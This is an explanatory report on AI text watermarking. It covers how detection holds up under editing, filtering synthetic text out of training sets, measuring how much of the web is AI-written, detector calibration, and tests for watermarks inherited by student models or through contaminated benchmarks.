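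These methods need an additional encoder, which makes the system more complicated. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that such methods withstand deliberate changes better, but left them out of their comparison because the encoder makes them harder to deploy. The provider has to run the encoder while generating text, and anyone who tests a large corpus has to run it on every document. The detector must also use the same version of the encoder for as long as marked text remains in circulation, since a new version could assign the same sentence a different position.

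Schemes that mark whole sentences also provide fewer pieces of evidence. A 400-token passage has perhaps 20 sentences, so each sentence has to carry much more of the mark than a single token does. Puccetti's warning about forgery also applies, because changing one number or adding "not" may barely affect the encoder's output. The mark could then remain on a statement the model never generated.

### Testing text that someone may have edited

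A developer or researcher with access to a detector can measure these losses on text similar to their own before relying on the results.

1. **Generate control texts.** Use the model whose mark you want to detect, and match the length, subject and language of the target documents. Confirm first that the detector finds the mark in the unedited versions.
2. **Edit copies in realistic ways.** Include synonym swaps, a continuous rewritten section, a paraphrase, a translation and a generated paragraph inside a longer human text. Keep the results for each type separate.
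3. **Fix the threshold on unmarked text.** Choose it before looking at the edited controls, and use unmarked documents of the same kind.
4. **Score each document before splitting it.** Count each combination of context and token only once. A repeated phrase produces the same score every time, so counting it ten times can make a coincidence look like strong evidence.
5. **Run a localised search as well**, if the detector offers one, with its correction for multiple tests.
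6. **Try every provider's detector you can access.** Allow for the number of detectors too, since each one adds another chance of a false positive.

If the unedited controls score no higher than unmarked text, the detector may have the wrong key, or it may divide the text into tokens differently from the model that generated it. If the unedited controls pass and the edited ones fail, comparing scores across types of edit will show which ones the detector cannot handle.

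The control results also determine how strong the evidence from a single verdict is. Suppose half of a collection's documents were originally watermarked, and editing has reduced the detection rate to 17% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result then raises the probability that a document was originally watermarked from 50% to about 94%, but a negative result lowers it only to about 46%.

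## Filtering AI-generated material out of a training set

Developers usually remove AI-generated documents from a training set to avoid model collapse, a decline in quality that occurs when successive generations of generative models train on the output of earlier ones. To do this, they have to classify millions of documents, many of them edited, translated or cut into pieces.

### Whether AI-generated training data does harm

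Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026), a literature survey, recounts their finding that indiscriminate training on generated content makes rare events disappear and narrows a model's behaviour. A sample of a model's output contains few of the rarest things the model has learned and omits some altogether. A model trained on that sample can't learn what is missing from it, and its own output omits a little more.

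*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a limit for the extreme case, in which each generation trains only on output from the one before. For data that follow a bell curve in *d* dimensions, the expected distance between the original distribution and the model after *T* generations is at least

1 − exp(−*T*²*d* / 128π*n*),

where *n* is the smallest sample that any generation trained on. A distance of 0 means identical distributions, and 1 means no overlap. With 1,000 dimensions and samples of 10,000 items, the minimum distance is about 0.02 after 10 generations, 0.46 after 50 and 0.92 after 100. Samples ten times as large would only let the process run about three times as long before it reached the same point. Keeping some real data helps much more, and according to the paper even 1% changes the picture.

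Real training sets mix human and AI-generated data, and the published results on such mixtures seem to conflict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which developers could mitigate collapse by accumulating real data across model generations instead of replacing it. It also cites a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's generalisation from improving.

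Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have produced. By that definition, a model can collapse and still be useful. Accumulation may prevent a runaway decline but still leave a model worse than one trained only on human text. Since the web mixes human and AI-generated text, this milder loss is the more realistic risk for now.

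There is little evidence that the milder loss matters in practice. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on partly synthetic text and found no drop in accuracy that they could attribute to the synthetic text. Their experiments were small, and without a drop they couldn't test whether filtering would restore accuracy. They also cite work in which models stayed fluent long after their factual accuracy began to fall, so developers can't rely on reading a model's answers to detect the damage.

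### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much web text is written or edited by AI. It sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, AI had written or edited the text on about 24% of such pages. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

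They used classifiers, which recognise AI text by its style, and corrected for the classifiers' errors. If a classifier flags a share *q* of all pages, catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI pages is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For example, if a classifier with *s* = 72.5% and *f* = 4.5% flags 25% of a collection, the true share is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues measured *s* on texts of known origin. They estimated *f* by running the classifiers on crawls from before 2022, which contain hardly any AI text, and counting every flag as an error. Their full model combines two classifiers and lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

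A simpler study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated a much higher 32.8% for English-only pages, although both teams used the same open classifier, Open Pangram.

Bestvater and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and didn't correct for AI pages that the classifier missed. Visokay and colleagues' threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before ChatGPT. If both studies describe the same pages, the stricter threshold must have caught only about 28% of the AI text. That seems low, because the developer's more accurate commercial classifier gave Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study, a similar overall share. Differences in which pages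 the teams counted may explain some of the gap. For now, the share of AI text on English pages could be anywhere from 10% to 33%.

AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages have a publication date in their code. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that roughly equal numbers of new articles had been AI-generated and human-written since late 2024. That is well short of a 2022 prediction, which Axios attributes to Europol, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

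### What a watermark filter would remove

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, 300,000 of them AI-generated. Of the AI-generated documents, 60% had a watermark when generated (the coverage), and half of those watermarks are still detectable. The detector also flags 1% of human documents. These numbers are illustrative, and an AI-generated share of 30% is near the top of the range for English pages.

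The filter removes 300,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 90,000 synthetic documents, along with 7,000 human-written ones by mistake. Of the 903,000 documents left, 210,000 are synthetic, or 23%. This ignores roughly 2,100 other synthetic documents that the detector would flag by accident. The next table keeps the other inputs fixed and varies coverage and survival.

| Coverage | Marks still detectable | Synthetic documents removed | Synthetic share of what remains |
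|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 90,000 | 23% |
| 100% | 50% | 150,000 | 18% |
| 60% | 100% | 180,000 | 15% |
| 60% | 17% | 30,600 | 28% |
| 10% | 50% | 15,000 | 29% |
| 10% | 100% | 30,000 | 28% |
| 95% | 95% | 270,750 | 4% |

The result depends only on the product of coverage and survival, so raising the lower one by a point helps more than raising the higher one. With coverage at 60% and survival at 50%, an extra point of survival removes another 1,800 synthetic documents, compared with 1,500 for an extra point of coverage. For less than 5% of the remaining text to be synthetic, the product must reach about 88%, for instance with both at 94%.

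For text already on the web, coverage is probably far lower than survival. Visokay and colleagues' latest crawl dates from mid-August 2026, less than two weeks after the EU's marking duty began and before OpenAI announced its text watermark. Most of the AI text in that crawl must therefore be unmarked, except for output from Google's models, and nobody can add a mark to it now. Filtering by watermark would remove little of this backlog, even if the watermark survived every kind of editing. Survival will matter more as marked text accumulates.

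### False positives on unfamiliar text

The example assumes that the detector, set to flag 1% of human documents, does flag 1%. Dao and colleagues tested whether watermark detectors match their intended false-positive rates. They set the rate at 1% and ran detectors for seven text watermarks, with 1,000 random keys each, mostly on 10,000 unmarked documents per collection. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of the documents.

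Many watermarks guarantee their false-positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged 10% of it, the average rate would be 1%, but a provider using one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%. The real differences were smaller, but for green lists, Gumbel-max and TextSeal, about 10% of keys gave too many false positives on ordinary web pages. As tested, these schemes use one preceding token as context, so a key that happens to favour common words after "the" raises the score of almost every English text.

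Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report, using the four preceding tokens as context, and found no bad keys on ordinary web pages or Wikipedia. On Python code, which repeats long passages such as licence notices, 4.4% of keys were bad.

A larger problem arises when the operator sets the threshold by calibration, choosing a score that 1% of a sample of unmarked text exceeds. This method assumes that new text will have similar scores. The trained version of SynthID-Text's detector needs calibration because no formula gives its scores on unmarked text. Dao and colleagues calibrated it separately for each key on 10,000 passages from C4, a collection of web pages, and then tested it on other collections.

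| Unmarked text | Average false-positive rate (intended: 1%) | Bad keys |
|---|---|---|
| Other web pages from C4 | 1.1% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 0% |
| arXiv papers | 2.0% | 95% |
| Technical chat logs | 7.7% | 100% |
| Enron company emails | 10.7% | 100% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 100% |
| Legal documents | 20.8% | 100% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 100% |

The error rate also drifted over time. When the detectors were calibrated on web text from one year and tested on text from later years, the share of bad keys rose faster for this detector than for any other.

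SynthID-Text's simpler detector averages the scores and has a formula for unmarked text. Its average false-positive rate stayed within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 1% in every collection, so the watermark itself doesn't cause the learned detector's errors. The simpler detector found 97.8% of marked 1,000-token texts, against 100% for the learned one. For a mixed training set, the simpler detector looks like the better choice.

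These results don't measure Google's or Anthropic's own services, whose detectors are not public. Dao and colleagues can't confirm that either company uses the learned version. A provider may also have calibrated its detector on code and legal text, but a developer who gets access to the detector should ask which kinds of text the provider used to calibrate it.

Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold to deal with unlucky keys. To keep the false-positive rate at *α*, the detector flags a text only if its p-value is at most *α*²/4, which is 0.0025% for a target of 1%. The rate then averages 0.0025% over all keys, so at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, or the average would be higher. The chance of either drawing one of these bad keys or flagging a given human text with a good one is therefore at most 1%.

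No key was bad at the stricter threshold. For texts of 1,000 tokens, detection hardly changed for textGrain and fell from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text's simpler detector. Detection fell more for short texts. The correction requires p-values that are valid for any kind of text, so it doesn't work for the calibrated detector.

A dataset builder can often skip this correction, since a key with a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1% would remove only another 7,000 human documents in the example. Miscalibration causes far larger losses. If all the documents were Python files and the detector flagged 34% of the human ones, the filter would remove 238,000 human files along with the 90,000 marked synthetic ones. If the detector flagged no other synthetic files, 31% of the remaining files would be synthetic, a larger share than before filtering.

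In practice, the detector would probably also flag about a third of the synthetic files without a detectable mark, since it can't distinguish them from human ones. That would remove another 71,400 files and bring the synthetic share back to 23%. If the detector wrongly flags human files and flags these unmarked synthetic files at the same rate, that rate affects how much data the developer loses but not the synthetic share.

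In a mixed collection, most of the human documents that a filter wrongly removes belong to a few kinds of text. If the 700,000 human documents were 630,000 web pages and 70,000 Python files, with false-positive rates of 1% and 34%, the filter would remove 6,300 pages and 23,800 files. Its overall false-positive rate would be 4.3%, but it would remove a third of the human-written code.

### What "no mark found" means

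Calibration can also make a detector miss marked text. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simplified tournament watermark like SynthID-Text's and a detector that reports "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The detector compares a document's score with scores from known marked and unmarked texts. It reports "not supported" when the score is too low for marked text but normal for unmarked text. If the score fits both groups or neither, the result is "inconclusive". They set the thresholds so that the detector would rule out the mark in 10% of marked documents.

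They then replaced 15% of the tokens at random but kept the thresholds from the unedited text. The detector wrongly ruled out the mark in 80% to 99.8% of marked documents. Each token's score depended on five tokens, so only about 44% of the scores survived, and most edited documents scored lower than nearly all the unedited ones.

When Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the detector on text with the same amount of editing, it again wrongly ruled out the mark in only about 10% of marked documents. But more results were inconclusive, including roughly half of those for documents of about 400 tokens. In a separate test with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector recognised 24% of marked 200-token documents and 90% of marked 3,200-token ones.

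The simulation used artificial word probabilities and random substitutions, so the exact percentages won't apply to real web pages. But a provider could easily repeat the mistake, because it has plenty of clean output for calibration and may not know how people later edit that output.

A dataset should therefore record "no mark found" as unknown origin, not as human. In the first filtering example, humans wrote 70% of all the documents and 77% of the unflagged ones, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence of human authorship, even when the detector works as intended.

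### Access to every provider's detector

A keyed detector finds only one provider's mark. If the 180,000 marked documents in the example were split equally among three providers and the developer could use only one detector, the filter would remove 30,000 synthetic documents instead of 90,000, and 28% of the remaining documents would be synthetic.

Using all three detectors would find the full 90,000, but with a 1% false positive rate for each, the filter would flag nearly 3% of the human documents, or about 20,800. To keep the total near 1%, the developer would have to set each detector's false positive rate to about a third of a percent, and each would then miss more marked text.

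Few developers can get access to a detector for text. Anthropic's is in private preview, and a company that wants to clean a training set doesn't obviously belong to any of the groups Anthropic admits. Image and audio datasets are easier to check because OpenAI opened its verification tool for both to automated queries in July 2026. Models that people run on their own computers may not watermark their output, or may have no provider that offers a detector.

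An AI company can test a crawl for its own watermark because it has the key. This would let it keep its models from training on their own earlier output. Such training is the closest real case to the feedback loop in model collapse theory. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* gives compliance with EU law as the reason for the watermark and does not mention filtering training data.

Even a weak detector can estimate fairly well what share of a collection is marked. Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to this than to judging single items, and compare them to wastewater tests that track a disease in a community. In the example, a detector that flags 50% of marked and 1% of unmarked documents would flag 9.82% of the collection. The formula for correcting a classifier's errors then gives a marked share of (9.82 − 1) / (50 − 1), or 18%, which is correct even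 though the detector missed half the marked documents. However, the developer has to know the 50% detection rate, which depends on how heavily people have edited the text.

A developer could make the same estimate for each website and leave out the worst ones. But a detector may wrongly flag hundreds of pages on one site because they share a template. Visokay and colleagues found that their classifier's false positives clustered in this way, so 50 flagged pages from one site may be little better evidence than a single flagged page.

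### Classifiers, sources and dates

Classifiers don't need a key, and they can recognise text from older models and from providers that don't use watermarks. They would do better than the watermark filter on the same 1,000,000 documents, given the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured. The figures for Pangram 4, a commercial classifier, are based on a detection rate of about 87%, calculated from its overlap with Open Pangram on one benchmark.

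| Filter | Synthetic documents removed | Human documents removed | Synthetic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark detectors, original example | 90,000 | 7,000 | 23% |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 217,500 | 31,500 | 11% |
| Open Pangram, pages in English and another language | 217,500 | 199,500 | 14% |
| Pangram 4 | 261,000 | 70 | 5% |

Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. So classifiers have the same calibration problem as SynthID-Text's learned detector. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but its maker charges by the word.

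The detection rates are less certain. The benchmark behind them uses mostly models from around 2023, and newer models may write differently. Detection is also worse outside English. On a multilingual benchmark, Open Pangram found 36% of the AI text and Pangram 4 found 71%. Dao and colleagues point out that classifiers don't guarantee a false-positive rate, and that earlier ones produced many more false positives on essays by people whose first language wasn't English. Removing such essays from a training set would make it less varied, which people worried about model collapse want to avoid.

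Classifiers also need more computation than most watermark tests, which require only the key and the software that splits text into tokens. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second in Visokay and colleagues' study. At that speed, one machine would need about nine hours for a million documents and about 20 months for the 1.6 billion suitable pages in an average crawl.

Myakala and colleagues score whole collections of text rather than individual documents. Their software measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences appear, and how much the text's predictability differs across three small language models. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text written before generative AI was common. A simple threshold produced four times the intended number of false positives, which a better calibration method fixed. They warn that a developer using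 the software can prune too much by removing a larger share of the collection than is synthetic.

Choosing sources carefully can greatly reduce the share of AI text in a training set, even without a detector. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI had written or edited the text on 29.5% of .com pages in August 2026, but only 6.1% of .edu and 5.8% of .gov pages. The share was 11.6% for the most linked-to sites and 27.5% for the least linked-to. A collection of university and government pages would thus contain less AI text than the watermark filter leaves in the example, but it would cover far fewer subjects and styles. Developers can select by source later if they record where each sample came from.

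The crawl date is the strongest evidence of human origin for most web text. A page in a 2021 crawl existed in 2021, whatever date the page itself gives. Some text from early language models was already online by then, but Pangram 4's results suggest that it was very rare.

Old crawls can also supply the real data that accumulation requires. Myakala and colleagues object that accumulation works only for developers who can tell real data from synthetic. That is true for new pages, but a developer can keep a pre-2022 corpus and add newer text to it without classifying anything. Such a corpus contains no new human writing and nothing about later events, so the developer still has to decide how much recent text to add.

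### Setting up a filter

1. **Start with sources and dates.** Keep the older crawls as a base, and estimate the synthetic share of recent text separately for each language and type of site. Where the share is low, a filter may remove more human than synthetic documents.
2. **Measure false positives on each kind of text.** Run every detector on documents from before 2022, with separate samples for code, legal text, email and each language. None of these can contain a current watermark, so every flag is an error. If 1% of old web pages and 30% of old code files exceed the threshold, code needs its own threshold or a different detector. Because error rates drift, add some recent text that is known to be human.
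3. **Measure detection on edited text.** Use marked samples that someone has edited as heavily as the target documents.
4. **Keep the scores.** A better threshold can then change the decision without another scan.
5. **Compare the collection before and after filtering.** Check how much of each language, subject and file type the filter removed. A sharp drop in one category that the old documents don't explain may be real AI text or a new false-positive problem, and a person should read a sample of the removed files.
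6. **Train two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data of the same size.** Test them on rare facts and unusual writing as well as average accuracy, because model collapse affects rare material first. If they perform equally well, as Myakala and colleagues' small experiment suggests they might, there is little reason to give up the human text that the filter removes.

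## Testing whether a language model was trained on watermarked text

Filters miss much of the watermarked text in a crawl, so some of it ends up in training sets. A language model trained on this text can learn the watermark's pattern, and anyone with the watermark key can test the model for it. The test is extremely sensitive when the tester has the model's weights and training texts, and much less sensitive when the tester has neither.

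### How a student picks up the pattern

Research on inherited text watermarks largely goes back to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024). Most of its experiments use green lists, with settings that multiply the odds of a green token by about 20. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely after "sky is", and the key puts only "grey" on the green list. Watermarked text will then contain "grey" about 95% of the time. A student model trained on enough of this text learns to predict "grey" after "sky is".

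The student doesn't learn the key. The green list for "sea is" is unrelated to the one for "sky is", so a student whose marked training text never included "sea is" should not favour green words after it. A tester therefore has to test the student on contexts that probably occurred in the marked text.

Watermarks such as Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text leave the teacher's word probabilities unchanged on average over all keys. But a provider reuses the same key, so its output favours the same words after the same contexts, and a student model trained on that output can learn this preference.

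### Running the test

If the tester has the student's weights, the test takes four steps:

1. Collect marked text from the teacher. The texts that the student trained on work best, but new output of the same kind will also do.
2. Run this text through the student. At each position, record the token that the student considers most likely to come next, whatever the text actually says.
3. Use the key and the preceding tokens of the text to check whether that prediction is green.
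4. Discard repeats, count the green predictions, and calculate how likely so many would be by chance.

If the student is available only through an API, the tester has to work with the text it generates:

1. Prompt the student with questions like those the teacher answered, and save the answers.
2. List the contexts that occur in the teacher's marked output.
3. Score only those tokens in the answers that follow a listed context.
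4. Discard repeats, including every context that was already in the prompt, and calculate the p-value.

With access to the student's weights, the tester can put the student into the right context at every position. Through an API, those contexts appear only when the student happens to generate them, so the tester needs far more text. In one API test, restricting the score to listed contexts lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² on the same 75,000 tokens.

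The student's tilt toward green tokens is usually small, so these tests often score hundreds of thousands of tokens, while ordinary watermark detection works on a few hundred. For example, if half the vocabulary is green and 53% of the student's 1,000 predictions are green, the result is 1.9 standard deviations above the expected 50%, with a p-value of about 0.03. With 47,000 predictions, the same 53% is 13 standard deviations above, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸.

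### False alarms from repeats and keys

As in ordinary detection, the test should count each pair of context and token only once, since repeats add no new evidence. This isn't enough here, because models also copy from the text they are given. If a marked text uses a phrase twice, almost any model will predict the second occurrence from the first. Even if the model never trained on marked text, the copied words are disproportionately green because the watermarked teacher generated them.

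Sander and colleagues checked for false alarms on models that had not trained on watermarked text, for which p-values should average 0.5. Counting each pair of context and token only once still gave an average of 0.05 with access to the model's weights and less than 10⁻³⁰ through an API. Also skipping contexts the model could already see raised the averages to 0.46 and 0.42, respectively.

Unlucky keys, like those Dao and colleagues found, are a bigger problem here. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) give the example of a key that raises the green share of ordinary text from 50% to 50.5%. That hardly matters in a single document, but over a million tokens it amounts to ten standard deviations, and a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text would get a p-value of about 10⁻²³. They tried 50 keys for each configuration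 on unmarked text and kept the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. A provider whose key is already in use can't choose again, but it can run the same test on models older than its watermark. If the test flags those models too, the key or the test is at fault.

The weight-based test doesn't work for some watermarks. WaterMax generates several versions of each passage and keeps the one that scores highest. This selects passages in which the most natural next word is often green, so even a model that never trained on watermarked text will often predict green words. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the test on such a model with about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text, the p-value was one in a million, compared with 0.93 for green-list text.

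### How much marked text leaves a trace

In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B, an older model of the same size, on six mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs had the green-list watermark. For the tests, they scored 225,000 predictions using the weights and 600,000 generated tokens using only the API.

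| Access to the student | Tester has the marked training texts | Tester has only similar marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | *p* below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | *p* below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked, below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% |
| API only | *p* below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | About 10% marked needed for *p* below 10⁻⁵ |

A provider is often between the two columns, because it has logs of its own output but doesn't know which answers the student trained on. When 5% of the training data was watermarked and the tester had access to the student's weights, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if 0.1% of the provider's test texts had been in the training set, and 10⁻¹⁶ if 5% had.

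The training method also matters, because a student that fits its data more closely inherits more of the watermark. In a smaller test on fully marked data, increasing the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Four passes through the data gave 10⁻³⁵, compared with 10⁻²¹ for one pass. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a common way to save memory, gave weaker evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. A student with 13 billion parameters gave nearly the same result as one with 7 billion.

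The number of preceding tokens that the watermark uses as context made an even larger difference. In an API test on 30,000 tokens, again with fully marked training data, the p-value for green lists was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one token of context, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Gumbel-max followed the same pattern. Longer contexts recur less often, so the student model sees fewer training examples of each one, and fewer of the contexts in the test are ones it saw in training. OpenAI's textGrain might therefore be harder for a student to inherit if it uses four preceding tokens, as in Dao and colleagues' reconstruction.

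### Distilling a reasoning model

The TextSeal paper describes a test much closer to what AI companies worry about, in which a student model learns mathematics from a stronger model's reasoning. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 work through 5,000 problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could not solve. The teacher wrote out its reasoning with one of three watermarks or none, and each watermark used the three preceding tokens as context. The researchers kept only complete, non-repetitive solutions that passed an answer check, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the student on each set.

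| Watermark | Solutions kept | Student's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test (64.5% before) | p-value of the inherited watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | Not given |

All three watermarks transferred from teacher to student models, including SynthID-Text, the method used to watermark Gemini's and Claude's output. Gumbel-max students had less training data because that watermark made the teacher get stuck in repetitive loops more often. When every student got the same amount of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

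The paper's figures for TextSeal are inconsistent. The table above follows the paper's summary of all the students, but its comparison of scoring methods gives p-values of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ for plain scoring and 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when tokens where the student was uncertain get more weight. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Any of these values would be overwhelming evidence if the test is valid, so it is a bigger weakness that the paper omits the p-value for the unmarked student. That value would have shown directly whether the procedure gives false alarms on long mathematical reasoning.

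The testers also worked under very favorable conditions. They had the student's weights and the exact solutions it trained on, and all the training data for each marked student came from one watermarked teacher. A company could come close to these conditions if a competitor released its model's weights and the company had kept logs of the answers it sold. It could not run the same test on a competitor's closed model.

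### Protecting datasets and benchmarks

A dataset's owner can also use inheritance, by having a language model rewrite the texts with a watermark before release. *Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with SynthID-Text and tested fine-tuned students using only their output. A separate language model estimated where the student had several plausible next words, and the test used the 40,000 most uncertain of 100,000 positions. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ in ten of twelve combinations of student and question-answering dataset. The other two, both with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini as the student, had marginal p-values of 0.03 and 0.05.

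Detection was less reliable on smaller datasets. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) fine-tuned four models on sets of 1,000 exam questions and ran each test 60 times at a threshold of 0.05. TRACE detected the watermark in 36 runs. The API test based on green lists detected it in 10, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The green-list test that uses the model's weights worked well on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters but was unreliable on those with 2 or 3 billion.

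Their own method, which succeeded in 58 of the 60 runs, marks which words appear together rather than word choice in context. It draws 250 secret pairs of common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs". A language model then edits the dataset so that the two words of a pair appear in the same question more often. To test a suspect model, the tester has it generate 20,000 questions. If the secret pairs occur together unusually often compared with all other possible pairs, the suspect model probably trained on the dataset. The test needs only generated text, but it works only for data that the owner edited before release, so it can't trace a chatbot's ordinary answers.

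Researchers compare models using sets of questions called benchmarks. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score no longer measures its ability. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) rewrote three benchmarks with green-list watermarks and trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. They replaced the web text with the benchmarks in a few of the 10,000 training steps.

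| Steps on the benchmarks | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.13 |
| 4 | *p* = 0.001, score up 4.3 points | *p* = 0.06, up 3.1 | *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁶, up 5.1 |
| 8 | *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁶, up 9.5 | *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁵, up 9.9 | *p* below 10⁻¹², up 10.2 |
| 16 | *p* below 10⁻¹², up 18.2 | *p* below 10⁻¹², up 24.9 | *p* below 10⁻¹², up 23.5 |

The test becomes convincing at about the point where contamination starts to distort the scores. ARC-Challenge is the hardest case because it is the shortest of the three, with 64,000 tokens. Text length also explains why a two-token context worked better here than one token or none, the reverse of the earlier result. The test counts each pair of context and prediction only once, and a short benchmark yielded 47,000 different pairs with a two-token context but only 5,000 with no context.

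Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, but a p-value doesn't measure that. The test loses power when the suspect model splits text into tokens differently from the model that rewrote the questions, and it can miss a model that trained only on the answers.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The benchmark experiment comes closest to testing full pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Four contaminated steps are 0.04% of the total, far below the 5% in the fine-tuning experiment. But the testers knew the exact questions, and each model saw them several times.

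Most marked documents in a web crawl, by contrast, appear only once or a few times, and nobody outside the company knows which ones the model saw. But a large provider uses its key on an enormous amount of text, so common contexts such as "sky is" will recur with the same green list in thousands of unrelated documents. A model could learn those green lists without memorising any document. Nobody seems to have published a test at the scale of a commercial model, which trains on trillions of tokens, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

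### A mark passed on through scores

A student model can also learn from a stronger model without training on its text. The student writes several answers to each question, the stronger model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student can't pick up a text watermark from the stronger model this way because the stronger model supplies only numerical scores.

In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a mark in the evaluator's scores instead. The evaluator has secret preferences about things that hardly affect quality. Some concern form, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks, or whether the last paragraph starts with "So" or "Therefore". Others concern method, such as whether a geometry problem is solved with or without coordinates. An answer that earns at least 60 of 100 points gains 5 more if it follows the secret preference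 and loses 5 if it does the opposite.

To test a student, the provider gives it new problems, counts the correct answers that follow the preferences and subtracts the correct answers that go against them. Many models tend to use double quotation marks anyway, so the provider compares the student's result with those of reference models trained without the marked scores. If *m* of 100 reference models have results at least as high as the student's, the p-value is (1 + *m*) / 101.

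Li and colleagues detected all eight marked student models, each of which scored higher than every reference model. None of 40 unmarked models from other families exceeded the threshold. With 100 reference models, the p-value can't fall below about 1%, so this test provides much weaker evidence than text watermarks, which can produce tiny p-values. Four two-way preferences also allow only 16 combinations, and the method can distinguish at most eight owners because any two owners' combinations must differ in at least two preferences.

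The reference models are the main practical obstacle. They had the same architecture, training data and training budget as the suspect model, and training one set of 100 took up to 20 million scored answers. A provider that suspects a competitor's closed model would not know which architecture, data or budget to copy.

The preferences largely survived ordinary fine-tuning. After 1,024 steps, the mark's effect on the student's choice between "Therefore" and "So" had fallen from 43.6 to 39.2 percentage points on one test. The effect on solution methods stayed at about 15 points, but rose to nearly 19 when training continued with unmarked scores from a different evaluator. Training designed to remove the mark weakened it considerably. Li and colleagues measured only the size of the preferences in these students and did not repeat the comparison with reference models.

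### What weakens an inherited watermark

Later training on unmarked text weakens a text watermark but doesn't necessarily erase it. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time on conversations written by people, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In that test, 10% of the first-round training data was watermarked, and the testers had the model's weights. With a smaller share or only API access, the same loss could hide the trace. Zhang and colleagues also report that SynthID-Text's trace remained highly significant after further training on a large unmarked dataset.

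Testing in a language other than that of the marked training text weakens the evidence even more. When a student fine-tuned on marked English text continued English Wikipedia articles, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. In four other languages, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.01. A tester who doesn't know what the student trained on can run the test in several languages and combine the p-values with a standard formula.

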